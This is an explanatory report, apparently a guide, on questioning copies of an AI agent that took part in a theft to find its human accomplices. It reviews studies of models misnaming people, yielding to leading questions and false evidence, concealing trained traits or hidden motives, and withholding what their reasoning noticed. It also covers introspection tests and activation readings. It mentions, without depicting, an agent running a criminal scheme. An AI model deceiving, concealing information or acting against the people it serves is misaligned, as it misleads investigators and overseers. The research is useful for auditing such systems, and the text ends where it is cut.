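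Across 2,925 such questions that gave only the two names, error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. Gemini had helped to write the questions, which may have lowered its error rate. More reasoning cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors from 23.9% to 6.2%, but GPT-5.2's only from 11.8% to 10.3%. When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight model settings made no errors, which shows that the models could compare two people when given the facts.

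The models often knew the facts, too. Hu and colleagues asked about the deciding details separately, and on its lower setting Claude got both details right for 76% of the items but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those. Fame doesn't explain the mistakes either, since every model did better when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two. The researchers conclude that the models were following a link between a person and a particular institution, award or field. They infer this from the answers, because they couldn't observe the models' internal workings or training data.

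A questioned copy might make the same mistake with an accomplice. If investigators ask who forged the papers in this case, it might name a customs broker because it has read that the broker was once questioned about forged papers, even if the broker never communicated with the agent.

Asking again is a poor way to catch this error, because the model often makes it confidently. Hu and colleagues tested a small Llama model with semantic entropy, a method that looks for answers whose meaning changes between attempts. The method scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Checking the answers against the scientists' true profiles scored 0.99. For a named person, the equivalent of those profiles is the agent's own records. Investigators should be suspicious when the only evidence connecting someone with the crime is public, such as a job or an old news story, and nothing connects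 them with the agent.

### The right name on the wrong person

Sometimes a model names the accomplice correctly but gives somebody else's description. *FactNet* (2026) tested models including GPT-4o on 2,000 factual questions, with no documents to consult. Of the wrong answers, 34% confused related things with similar names. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the questions covered more than people, so the figure shows only that this kind of mix-up was common.

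An agent can easily make this mistake because its records may contain little about a contact beyond a name. Suppose the only surviving message from Owen Pritchard says that he can collect at six. A copy asked to describe him may take the name from the message and the rest from its weights, which associate that name with a dentist in Harrogate. The description would then mix true details about different people. Deng and Sinchaisri found that memory software can cause the same confusion when it stores two people under one first name.

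The sign of a sincere mistake is a description that points to two people. If the phone number in the logs belongs to a courier but the model describes a dentist's career, at least one of those details is wrong. Investigators should look for the source of each detail separately, starting with whatever the agent used to reach its contact, such as a phone number or a marketplace account. They should set aside a home address that appears nowhere in the agent's files, even if there is a house at that address.

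### The right person in the wrong role

Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, once worked for a company that printed banknotes, and he told the authorities about bribes paid to foreign officials to win contracts. By 2023, ChatGPT was telling users that Hood himself had gone to prison for bribery, though nobody had ever charged him. In 2024 Martin Bernklau, a German journalist, entered his name into Microsoft's Copilot, which described him as a child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric hospital and a swindler of widows. He had covered cases of this kind during his years of reporting on criminal trials.

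The exact cause of these errors isn't publicly known. Most likely, each man's name appeared near words for the crime in a lot of accurate text, and the models reproduced the connection but not his role in it. An agent's records could lead to the same error. Somebody who refused to help, reported the scheme or lost money in it may appear in as many messages about the crime as the accomplices do. The maintainer who rejected the malicious code in the AISI incident is one example.

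A model can also learn a false accusation directly from false text. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, used Facebook posts about the 2019–20 Australian bushfires that falsely said police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model separately on the false posts, corrected versions and neutral text, with three runs for each, then asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

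Models trained on the false posts claimed there had been arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 for models trained on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 for those trained on neutral text. The three training runs on false posts led to 5, 2 and 8 such claims in 12 answers each. Ten of the twelve requests never mentioned arson, but 13 of the 15 claims came in response to those ten.

The models often got the number wrong but still repeated the accusation. Only seven of the 15 answers gave the figure of 183, and others gave 133, 18 or 13. Tian and Rizoiu then varied the number and the wording separately, and found that the accusation came from the wording. When the posts said "arrests for arson", 58% of answers claimed there had been arrests, even if the posts gave the correct number, 24. No answers made that claim when the posts described the charges accurately, even with the inflated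 number.

The experiment covers one story and names no individuals, so it doesn't show how often a model would accuse a particular person. But if a copy has learned a mistaken accusation from press reports, checking the numbers and dates in its answer may not reveal the mistake, because those details can be right even when the role it gives someone is wrong.

To catch a role error, investigators should look for an innocent reason why the person appears near the crime. They should find out what Sam Doyle did and what the agent told him, since his name will appear throughout the warehouse messages whether or not he was an accomplice.

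### True details around a false charge

In 2024, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen in Norway with no connection to any crime, asked ChatGPT about himself. It produced an account in which he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year sentence. The account had the correct number and sex of his children and the correct home town, according to noyb, a privacy organisation that took up his case.

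Details like these make an accusation sound well researched, and an investigator who checks them will find that they are true. But the details and the accusation may have different origins, since a model can have accurate information about a man's family and still make up the claim that he committed murder.

Suppose a copy makes eight statements about Sam Doyle. Seven of them check out, including his age, his employer and the hours he works. The eighth is that he knew the goods were stolen. The seven correct statements can't help to decide whether he knew, because an innocent Sam Doyle would have the same age, employer and hours.

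A detail that could only have come from the agent's dealings is stronger evidence, provided that the investigators haven't mentioned it themselves. If the copy gives the code that Doyle used to open the loading bay, it is probably drawing on a real record, and Doyle probably did deal with the agent. But he would also have opened the bay for a delivery he thought was legitimate, so the code doesn't show that he knowingly helped.

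## Questioning the copy without supplying the answer

Everything an investigator says enters the copy's context window and influences its next answer. If an investigator mentions the code for the loading bay, the copy may repeat it three questions later as if it came from the agent's records. The copy may repeat a name in the same way, and a determined questioner can lead it to say much more than a name.

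### A confession to an impossible hack

In 2026 Paul Heaton, a criminologist at the University of Pennsylvania, spent a weekend trying to make ChatGPT confess to something it could not have done. The Intercept reports that he accused it of hacking into his email and sending text messages to his contacts. ChatGPT denied it. Heaton then told it that things would go better if it admitted what it had done. It still denied the hack and replied that it would not "produce a false confession" (Knox, 2026, *Amanda Knox: A Chatbot's False Confession*).

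Heaton then found the name of a real OpenAI employee and falsely told ChatGPT that this person had confirmed that a flaw in the code had let ChatGPT into his accounts. Heaton said ChatGPT's replies still treated the hack as impossible but conceded that it couldn't prove him wrong. He offered to write a confession and reworded it until ChatGPT endorsed it. The final text said that "OpenAI's investigation concluded" that a system linked to the chat had sent the messages, and added, "I accept this conclusion".

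Heaton supplied the investigation, the flaw and most of the wording, and nothing in that statement is a memory of hacking. But someone who saw only the last page would think that a company inquiry had backed up an admission.

This was one informal trial with one chatbot, and the chatbot was confessing, not accusing someone else. A questioned copy might do better or worse. It might do worse because ChatGPT had a good reason to reject the story, since it had no access to Heaton's email. A copy of an agent that did hire couriers has no such reason to reject the suggestion that Priya Nair was one of them.

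The lie also worked where Heaton's own insistence had failed. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) treats deferring to a source and agreeing with the user as separate tendencies. So a copy that resists an investigator's opinion may still give in when told "the developer has confirmed it".

### How often models accept a false suggestion

Models sometimes make false admissions without any of this pressure. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) asked three models about four traits that nobody had trained them to have, such as making up citations, with 40 questions for each trait. Llama-3.3-70B, a model from 2024, falsely admitted to the traits in 17.5% to 20% of cases. Two newer Qwen models did so in 0% to 2.5%. Small changes in wording also mattered. In another set of questions, Llama said yes when asked if it had a "hidden objective" and no when asked about a "secret objective".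 An investigator therefore can't assume that an error rate measured on one model, or even with one phrasing, applies to another.

No published experiment appears to use leading questions to push a model to name accomplices. The nearest one uses Werewolf, a party game in which villagers try to work out which players are secretly wolves. In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 200 games and collected 1,224 messages in which one player voiced suspicion of another. They showed the messages to 40 versions of open-weight models and asked how far each message changed the model's view of the accused, from −3 (towards villager) to +3 (towards wolf).

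After a direct accusation, suspicion of the accused rose by an average of 0.98 if the accuser was a villager and 0.74 if the accuser was a wolf. When a model already trusted the accuser, the accuser's side made almost no difference. The larger models resisted wolves they already distrusted. Some increase in suspicion is reasonable, since an accusation carries some information. The study also did not include the leading commercial models. But a copy is likely to treat a police investigator as a trusted source, and trusted sources moved the models most.

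Other tests of how models handle false premises had mixed results. Before releasing *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a Swiss open model, its developers asked it about a fictitious lawsuit against a private person. It almost always rejected the premise, except in Serbian, the one language in the test with relatively little training text. In *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025), the best of three older models rejected 84% of false assumptions, while a Mistral model accepted 92%.

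A model can also present a user's suggestion as its own idea. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave five models ordinary tasks and added a confident but wrong hint from the user, usually starting with "I think". Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on one set of computer tasks fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. In a coding task, the user blamed a particular function, and Gemini 3.5 Flash later described this suspicion as "my gut feeling". In the two models checked for this, such first-person claims were more than twice as common with a hint as without one on the same tasks. If an investigator mentions Priya Nair, the copy may later write "I recall Priya" only because her name was in the question.

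### Reid, PEACE and the Knox case

Heaton took his tactics from the Reid technique, which American police have used since the 1950s. It usually begins with an accusation and builds psychological pressure, and it teaches officers to disregard denials. US law also lets police lie about their evidence. French (2019), in *The Cutting Edge of Confession Evidence*, describes a growing body of research in which researchers blame such methods for false confessions. Buckley (2024), writing for the company that teaches the technique, disagrees. In *Research Scientist Gets It Wrong*, he attributes false confessions to misconduct such as threats, promises of leniency and excessively long questioning. A copy doesn't get tired, and in Heaton's trial the promise of leniency failed but false evidence worked. Investigators should therefore never use false evidence on a copy, whatever they think of using it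 on human suspects.

The main alternative is PEACE, which police in England and Wales adopted in the 1990s. The letters stand for planning and preparation, engage and explain, account, closure, and evaluation. The interviewer asks for a full account before comparing it with the evidence. The purpose is to collect reliable information, whether or not the suspect makes an admission. The Intercept reports that such methods still produce confessions and that these confessions are more reliable.

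Pressure can also make a person accuse someone else. In November 2007, police in Perugia questioned Amanda Knox, a 20-year-old American student, about the murder of her flatmate, Meredith Kercher. Knox describes 53 hours of questioning over five days, without a lawyer and in a language she barely spoke. The police had found a text message from her to Patrick Lumumba, who ran the bar where she worked, and misread it as an arrangement to meet on the night of the murder. In the early hours of 6 November, she signed statements naming Lumumba as the killer. He had been at his bar that night, but the police held him for two weeks.

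Italy's highest court cleared Knox of the murder in 2015. In 2019 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Italy had violated her rights by questioning her without a lawyer or a proper interpreter. But in 2024 a court in Florence again convicted her of slandering Lumumba, this time relying on a note she wrote later that day rather than on the signed statements. The highest court upheld the conviction in January 2025.

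The police suspected Lumumba before Knox named him, so her statement couldn't confirm their suspicion. Likewise, a copy's statement can't confirm the investigators' suspicion if the copy got the name from them.

### Open questions and permission not to know

Investigators should write their questions before the first session and remove every name, every detail known only from the records, and every assumption they can find. "What do your records show about how the boxes left the warehouse?" assumes much less than "Who drove the van?" Open questions have to come first because once a name is in the copy's context, nobody can tell whether the copy's later mention of it is independent.

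The instructions should say that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer, that the records may be incomplete, and that there may have been no human helpers. Training often rewards models for guessing, so the instructions should also tell the copy that this interview doesn't. These instructions probably won't be enough on their own. Wu and colleagues tried a comparable measure, a general warning that users may suggest the wrong solution. The warning reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss on the computer tasks from 46.7% to 18.3%, but had no effect on its loss on a set of software bugs.

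Investigators will still want to follow up on an answer that looks incomplete. If they ask "Are you sure it wasn't Priya?", they reveal the answer they hope to hear. A better follow-up, used in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), is to ask whether the last response contained inaccurate statements or left out key facts. Investigators should ask this after every answer, because asking it only after unwelcome ones would hint that they want a different answer.

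### Fresh copies and a questioner who doesn't know the suspects

Investigators can start each line of questioning with a fresh copy from the same frozen files. The copy won't remember earlier interviews, as a human witness would. If they instead ask one copy about the van and then about the money, a name they let slip in the first conversation can turn up in the second as a recollection.

The copies should not read one another's answers. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) studies how agents take on false memories from each other, as happened with the invented mailing list in the AI Village. Even when investigators keep the copies apart, twenty matching answers are not twenty independent pieces of evidence, since all the copies share the same weights and records.

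The person asking the questions shouldn't know who the suspects are. Someone who does know may ask one more question when an answer comes close to naming a suspect, or stop as soon as the copy names one. The simplest solution is to have software ask the questions from a script, with the same follow-ups each time. If another language model asks the questions, investigators must keep the case file from it too.

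### Lists of suspects and fillers

Investigators should show a copy names only after asking the open questions. The list can work like a police line-up, which puts a suspect among fillers, people the police know to be uninvolved. It should contain only one suspect, because if everyone on it is a suspect, investigators can't recognize a wrong pick. They should also change the order of the names from copy to copy and offer "none of them" and "I don't know" as answers.

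If Sam Doyle, the warehouse clerk, is the only person on the list who appears in the agent's records, the copy may pick him for that reason alone. Some fillers should therefore be contacts whom investigators have already cleared, such as a locksmith who did an ordinary job for the agent. Others can be real people with similar jobs who never dealt with the agent, and a few can be invented.

Famous names make poor fillers. *WHODUNIT* (Gupta, 2025) found that older GPT models identified the culprits in mystery stories less accurately when certain names, particularly widely known ones, replaced the characters' original names. Default names such as Elena Vasquez are also unsuitable, because the copy may favour them whatever the question.

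Some lists should contain no suspect. Models find these hard. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), 28 models averaged 74% on ordinary multiple-choice questions but 35% when the right answer was "none of the above". *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) describes models that kept recalculating to make their result match a listed option. Both studies used older models and academic questions, but a copy might similarly reinterpret its records until somebody on the list fits.

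Investigators can avoid the list by asking about each person separately, in a fresh copy each time. This brings up another problem, which Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, call suggestibility. When a model knows little about a subject, merely putting a claim in front of it can raise its confidence in the claim. It may then give high confidence to several claims that can't all be true. Their remedy is to divide the confidence in one claim by the total for all the competing claims, if that total is more than 1:

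adjusted confidence in A = c(A) ÷ max(1, c(A) + c(B) + c(C) + …)

Suppose one person drove the van. Separate copies give 70% confidence that it was Priya Nair, 65% that it was Owen Pritchard and 60% that it was Sam Doyle. These add up to 195%, so the adjusted figure for Priya is 70 ÷ 195, or about 36%. An investigator who had asked only about her would have recorded 70%.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested a small Qwen model on 1,000 trivia questions, with ten candidate answers for each, and found that the total tended to be higher on questions the model got wrong. The adjustment works only if no more than one of the alternatives can be true. It suits "who drove?" but not "who knowingly helped?", because several people may have helped. It also can't rule out that the driver was somebody investigators never asked about.

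### Invented plots and questions with known answers

In a control session, investigators use the same script to ask the copy about a plot that never happened. They might ask how boxes left a different warehouse in a week when the infrastructure logs show no such activity. Any accomplice the copy names is an error. Investigators can use these errors, along with the copy's choices of fillers, to estimate the false-naming rate, which is the share of uninvolved people the copy names when questioned this way.

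Published scores can't replace these sessions. *ENGRAM* (2025), which describes a memory system for agents, leaves misleading and unanswerable questions out of its overall results and says this is common practice. Deng and Sinchaisri found that memory software can fetch unrelated notes when the store holds no answer. The copy's prompt in a control session may therefore contain notes about real contacts, and the session tests whether the copy adds these people to the invented plot.

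A copy that answers "I don't know" to everything would pass all these tests and be useless. The script should also include questions whose answers investigators already have from the logs, such as which account confirmed a particular delivery. *SpeakerMem-R1* (2026) compares four memory methods on group chats. Mem0 was the best at declining unanswerable questions, with 82%, but had the lowest overall score, 20%.

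### The full transcript

Investigators should keep the instructions, every note the memory software fetched, the decoding settings and all the sessions, including the ones they consider failures. Questioning a copy takes little effort, so someone could run a hundred sessions, get Priya's name in three of them, and show a court only those three.

If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the transcript should include that too. Wu and colleagues studied three Gemini models in simulated customer service, where customers proposed unhelpful solutions. The models usually recognised the problem in their reasoning, but in 23% to 34% of those cases they didn't tell the customer. A copy could similarly reason that nothing in its records mentions Priya and then name her anyway.

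### The same interview, done badly and done well

Suppose investigators suspect Priya Nair because she rented a van that week. In fact, Owen Pritchard collected the goods, and the agent never dealt with Nair.

In the bad version, the investigator says that Priya Nair drove the van and asks how much the agent paid her. The copy answers that it has no record of a payment. The investigator says the developer has confirmed that some records are missing, and asks it to think again. The copy replies that it probably arranged the collection with Priya and would have paid her around £200. The investigator asks it to confirm that she knew the goods were stolen, and it says this seems likely given her role. The investigator then writes a summary, and the copy agrees to it. Priya's name, the van and the claim that she knew the goods were stolen all came from the investigator's questions, and the copy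 made up the £200 to fit them.

In the good version, a questioner who has never heard of Priya asks what the records show about how the boxes left the warehouse, and says that it is fine if they show nothing. The copy quotes a message in which an account called "op_courier" offers to collect at six. The copy adds that it can't see who came. The questioner asks whether the records show what the account's owner had been told, and the copy finds nothing. Investigators can check the quotation and trace the account, and nobody has accused Priya of anything.

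A reviewer who wasn't in the room can look for these signs:

| In the transcript | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The questioner uses a name before the copy does | The question supplied the name | Disregard it and put an open question to a fresh copy |
| The copy "remembers" someone the questioner has mentioned, but quotes no message | It has restated the suggestion as its own | Search the files for a line written before the interview |
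| A denial turns into an admission after a claim about new evidence | It has deferred to the claimed source | Go back to the answer it gave before the claim |
| The reasoning finds no match, but the answer picks someone from the list | The list has prompted a choice | Don't treat the choice as an identification |
| The answer changes when a synonym replaces one word | The wording is deciding the answer | Run several wordings and report all the results |
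| The copy names people in the invented plot | It is guessing or misplacing real contacts | Count the error and distrust similar answers about the real plot |

### What investigators lose by never pressing

Neutral questioning will miss some accomplices, partly because memory software often finds notes by comparing them with the words of the question. "Who helped?" may not bring up a note about Owen Pritchard that a question containing his name would find. Investigators can find more of these notes by including dates, places and account numbers in their questions, or by reading the whole memory store themselves.

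The other reason is that a copy may be hiding something, and an open question makes it easy to leave out the main accomplice. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) found that more direct questioning drew more true admissions from models trained to conceal a trait, but that a model with nothing to hide sometimes invented a goal when pressed. The transcript alone therefore won't show which admissions are true.

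PEACE allows an interviewer to challenge an account, and investigators can do this with a copy once they have finished the open questions. They might show it a genuine payment record and ask what the payment was for. They should use separate copies for this, say nothing false, and press just as hard about fillers and invented plots. If the copies name the locksmith as readily as they name Owen Pritchard, investigators have learned nothing about Owen by pressing them. If they name Owen far more often, investigators have a good reason to look for his phone number in the logs, though they still need to find out whether he knew what he was carrying.

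## Whether a model can report on itself, and what activation readings add

Investigators can check a copy's claim about Owen Pritchard if it quotes his message. If the copy says only that it remembers him, that claim is useful evidence only if the copy knows more about its own past and contents than an outsider could work out from the same files.

Researchers use "introspection" to mean that a model reports its internal states by accessing them rather than guessing from outside cues. Those states are activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes each token. They exist only while the model runs, so a copy started from saved files doesn't normally have the activations the original had when it dealt with Owen. If the original conversation survives, the copy can read it and compute almost the same activations, because it has the same weights. If the conversation is gone, the copy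 could report only its state during the interview, even with perfect introspection.

### The concept-injection test

Asking a model about its thoughts proves little, because its training text is full of people describing theirs. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, instead put a known signal into several Claude models and asked whether they noticed. To make a signal for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. The result is a vector, v. Adding it to the activations h at one layer, with strength α, pushes the model towards the concept:

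h′ = h + α × v

Lindsey told each model that a researcher might inject a thought, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the publicly released models never claimed to notice one.

In the successful trials the model reported the injection before it had written anything about the concept, so it couldn't have worked out the answer by reading its own words. But Lindsey could verify only that the model had detected something and named it correctly. When a model added that the thought seemed "overly intense", it may have made that up.

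In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the signal for "bread" before the word appeared, the model more often accepted the word as its own and invented a reason for saying it. So even if a copy agrees that it wrote a certain note about Owen and explains why, investigators still need the software's records to show who wrote it.

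People make the same mistake. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes experiments in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces and researchers secretly swapped the photographs. Many participants then gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. The researchers could detect this only because they had recorded the original choice.

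### Noticing something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection test on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. They counted separately how often a model noticed an injection and how often it named the right concept. Both rates depended heavily on which layer received the injection.

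| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the injection, from worst layer to best | 3.6% to 53.9% | 4.3% to 31.7% |
| Named the right concept, from worst layer to best | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0.7% to 12.9% |
| Claimed an injection when there was none | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those guesses were "apple". "Dog" came second. The wrong guesses seemed unrelated to the injected concepts and tended to be common, pleasant, solid things. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models could tell that something unusual had happened but not what it was, and guessed the concept.

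Their other experiments support this. When they made Qwen output the concept word before the test began, correct naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points, while detection rose by at most 11.4. When they stopped the injection just before Qwen started to answer, it detected the injection about as often as before, but for injections in the later layers its answers mentioned the right concept much less often. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, while right ones came after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. The right answers seem to come mostly from the injected signal, which keeps making the model more likely to mention the concept until it does.

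Even a model's reports of noticing an injected thought should be discounted somewhat. At one setting, a Qwen model with an injected thought also answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At that setting, it answered yes more often when asked whether it noticed an injected thought. At many layers, though, it answered yes about another model as often as about itself.

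A questioned copy could make a similar mistake. Its files might show that somebody collected the boxes, and the copy might then fill in a default name. The comparison has limits, because Lederman and Mahowald's models had no records to consult and nobody has run this experiment with memories of people. It is still a good reason to record "somebody helped" and "it was Priya Nair" as separate claims and to look for evidence of each, since the copy may have learned the first from a real message and supplied the second out of habit.

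When investigators question a model without the case files to find its default names, they should use the interview's own questions and not simply ask it to name a person, because the default answer can depend on the question. Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to "Name a word", but only 2.4% when asked to "Pick a random word". Llama hardly ever answers "apple" to "Name a word" and more often answers "cloud", yet "apple" was still its most common wrong guess in the injection test.

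### Whether the copy knows itself better than an outsider does

Researchers disagree about what the injection results mean. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found moderate detection rates and no false alarms across varied prompts, and traced the ability largely to post-training. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) warns that injections can make models more likely to answer yes, which distorts any yes-or-no test. Asking models where the injection happened reduces that problem. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) took this approach and argues that the models' reports meet Lindsey's conditions for introspection.

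Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, think the evidence is insufficient. They added trials in which they tampered with the text a model read instead of its activations. Three open models couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of tampering apart, so they may have noticed only that something was odd. A copy that says part of its record "feels wrong" could likewise be reacting to strange wording in the file.

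Singh and colleagues also re-examined a test in which models predicted labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input text did equally well, so the task didn't require inside knowledge. They add that success on such a task wouldn't settle whether a model can introspect. A model also computes its answer from activations when it judges whether a film review is positive, and that isn't considered introspection.

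Some of the better evidence for self-knowledge comes from what models do rather than what they say about themselves. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) had models play a game where they could answer a question or pass it to a teammate. A model with some sense of its own uncertainty should pass on the questions it would get wrong. Many models did this to some extent, and newer ones did it more. But after Ackerman allowed for visible signs that a question was hard, the correlation between passing and being wrong never exceeded 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. A copy may have only a weak sense of whether it knows who drove the van, which is another reason to let it decline.

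Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested a different kind of self-knowledge, whether models know how they generally behave. They measured 12 models on nine tests, such as how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. They then asked each model to predict its own rates in different situations, and compared its predictions with others that didn't depend on self-knowledge.

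| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's real behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given its own past results | 0.19 |
| A different model, given the same past results | 0.28 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, given those questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, given those questions | 0.35 |

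When the models had only a description to go on, their predictions about themselves were almost useless. More information improved their predictions, but it improved an outsider's at least as much. The largest models showed no detectable advantage in predicting themselves. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models have learned from their training text how AI assistants tend to behave, and repeat this when asked about themselves.

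These were predictions about tendencies, so they don't directly measure a copy's memory of one courier. But they weaken the case that a copy of the agent is best at interpreting the agent's records. Investigators could give the same logs to a different model, or to a person, and probably lose little.

The models also judged themselves more favorably than AI agents in general. On tests where a high rate was harmful, they put their own rate about 15 percentage points lower when they had only a description. A copy that plays down what the agent did might attribute more of the scheme to its human contacts. Nobody has tested this, but investigators should be wary if a copy describes a courier as the planner and the agent as a go-between.

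A good explanation of a mistake also gives little reason to trust the next answer. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, showed six models three short exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each to a writer aged 17, 28 or 45. Lee then told the models the correct matches and asked them to explain their choices. DeepSeek V4 sounded the most self-critical, using some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations. When given only the answers and the possible writers, it also had the lowest accuracy of the six (23%, where guessing would score 33%) and the highest average confidence (88%).

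Lee used only three texts, and DeepSeek couldn't have learned from its own explanations because each session started afresh. But investigators will probably get similarly fluent explanations. If a copy gives a thoughtful account of how it confused Priya with somebody else, the next name it gives still needs just as much checking.

### How natural language autoencoders work

If a copy can't reliably describe its own state, investigators might use a separate tool to describe what its internal signals represent. Such a description is an activation reading. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool that writes these descriptions in ordinary English.

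Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains the method, which uses two modified copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a description z. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Its attempt is ĥ(z). Training rewards the verbaliser when the rebuilt activation is close to the original:

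reward = −‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

The reward measures how well the description identifies the activation, not whether its sentences are true. Šekrst and Geld give the example of a description that links an activation to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", then adds that the model has decided to soften bad news. If the first part is enough to rebuild the activation, the second part can be false without lowering the reward. Similarly, a reading might be right that the copy is processing something about a courier but wrong that the courier knew about the theft.

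Readings can still reveal things that a model doesn't report unprompted. Anthropic gave a version of Claude a hidden motive and set an auditor to find it. The auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts when it had readings but no access to the training data that had created the motive, and in under 3% when it had other tools but no readings. Anthropic also found that readings can include made-up details. One contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text that the model had read. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur across readings and try to confirm them by other methods.

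### Three wrong names for Jonn Hart

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how useful and accurate these readings are, using four published autoencoders for open models. A separate AI judge saw only the reading and answered multiple-choice questions about the original text, such as its topic or whether a certain name appeared in it. It got 79% to 86% right. But when a judge checked each claim in the readings against the text, 76% to 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by it. Some of the unsupported claims could be true of the model's internal processing, which this check didn't cover.

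In one example, the original text gives Di'Jonn Grizzell as the real name of a man whose stage name is Jonn Hart. The reading correctly describes a clause about somebody's real name, but gives that name as Kristopher Ellis, the surname as Scott Gellell, and the full name as Tracy Ellzell. An investigator would learn that the text reveals a man's identity, but would have three wrong names for him.

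The training method may explain why the invented surnames resemble "Grizzell". Šekrst and Geld report that when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed claims from readings, removing a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction most, but removing a false claim related to the text did more harm than removing an unrelated one. Training may therefore give some reward for a name that is nearly right.

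Suppose a message states that the account "op_courier" belongs to Owen Pritchard. An activation reading might give the name as "Evan Pritchett", and a real person by that name may well live nearby. Investigators can avoid this mistake by checking the message itself. If no message contains a name, they have nothing to check the reading against.

More training doesn't solve the problem. Lek and colleagues trained autoencoders for three models and found that as reconstruction improved, the readings became more informative but contained more unsupported claims. The useful information included some about roles, which the researchers tested by comparing readings of closely matched texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". After a few hundred training steps, the judge typically assigned the right answer about 3 to 11 times as much probability when given the correct text's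 reading as when given the other text's reading. The researchers' own variant, Flow-NLA, slowed the growth in unsupported claims but didn't eliminate them.

Another tool, the activation oracle, takes a model's activations and answers questions about them. An investigator could ask it whom the activations concern, but a question that assumes there was an accomplice could lead an oracle just as it leads a copy. Models explain their own activations better than they explain other models'. Singh and colleagues don't count this as introspection. They attribute it to training, since a model learns to work with its own internal signals.

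These tools are also language models with their own knowledge and habits. An autoencoder built from the agent's model probably defaults to the same names. If the copy names Elena Vasquez and her name also appears in the reading, the match may come from that shared default, so investigators can't assume the reading independently confirms the name.

### Whether the model met the name in training

Investigators may also want to know whether a name could have come from the model's weights. In *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, Zhu and Yang (2026) test this by giving the model a person's name and a list of related names and places, and asking who the person is. They then repeat the question, for instance with the list in a different order. The answers should repeat the same facts more consistently if the model was trained on text about the person. A classifier trained on known cases then uses the similarity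 of the answers to predict whether it was.

On a small open model, OpenLLaMA-7B, the best version reached a balanced accuracy of 93%, where guessing would score 50%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on people the model had encountered and people it hadn't. The detection rate was lower at a stricter setting that wrongly flagged only 1% of unfamiliar names, where the best methods identified between 59% and 72.5% of the people the model had encountered.

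The test was probably easier than a real case. The familiar people came from Wikipedia, and Zhu and Yang made the unfamiliar ones by joining halves of two real names and adding clues from unrelated pages. A courier mentioned once in a local newspaper would be harder to classify. Their theory also assumes that a model never makes up facts about someone it hasn't read about. If a copy does make up facts, and describes an invented person the same way every time, the test could indicate that the model had read about that person.

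Even a perfect test would show only that the model had seen a name in training. Training text contains the names of victims, journalists, witnesses and people with no connection to any crime. If somebody later trained the model on the agent's own transcripts, those would include people who refused to help. A positive result weakens an unsupported accusation against Priya Nair, because it gives an innocent explanation for how the copy came up with her name. If the result is negative, the agent still may not have dealt with her, since a model can make up a plausible name it has never seen.

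### Using a reading in an investigation

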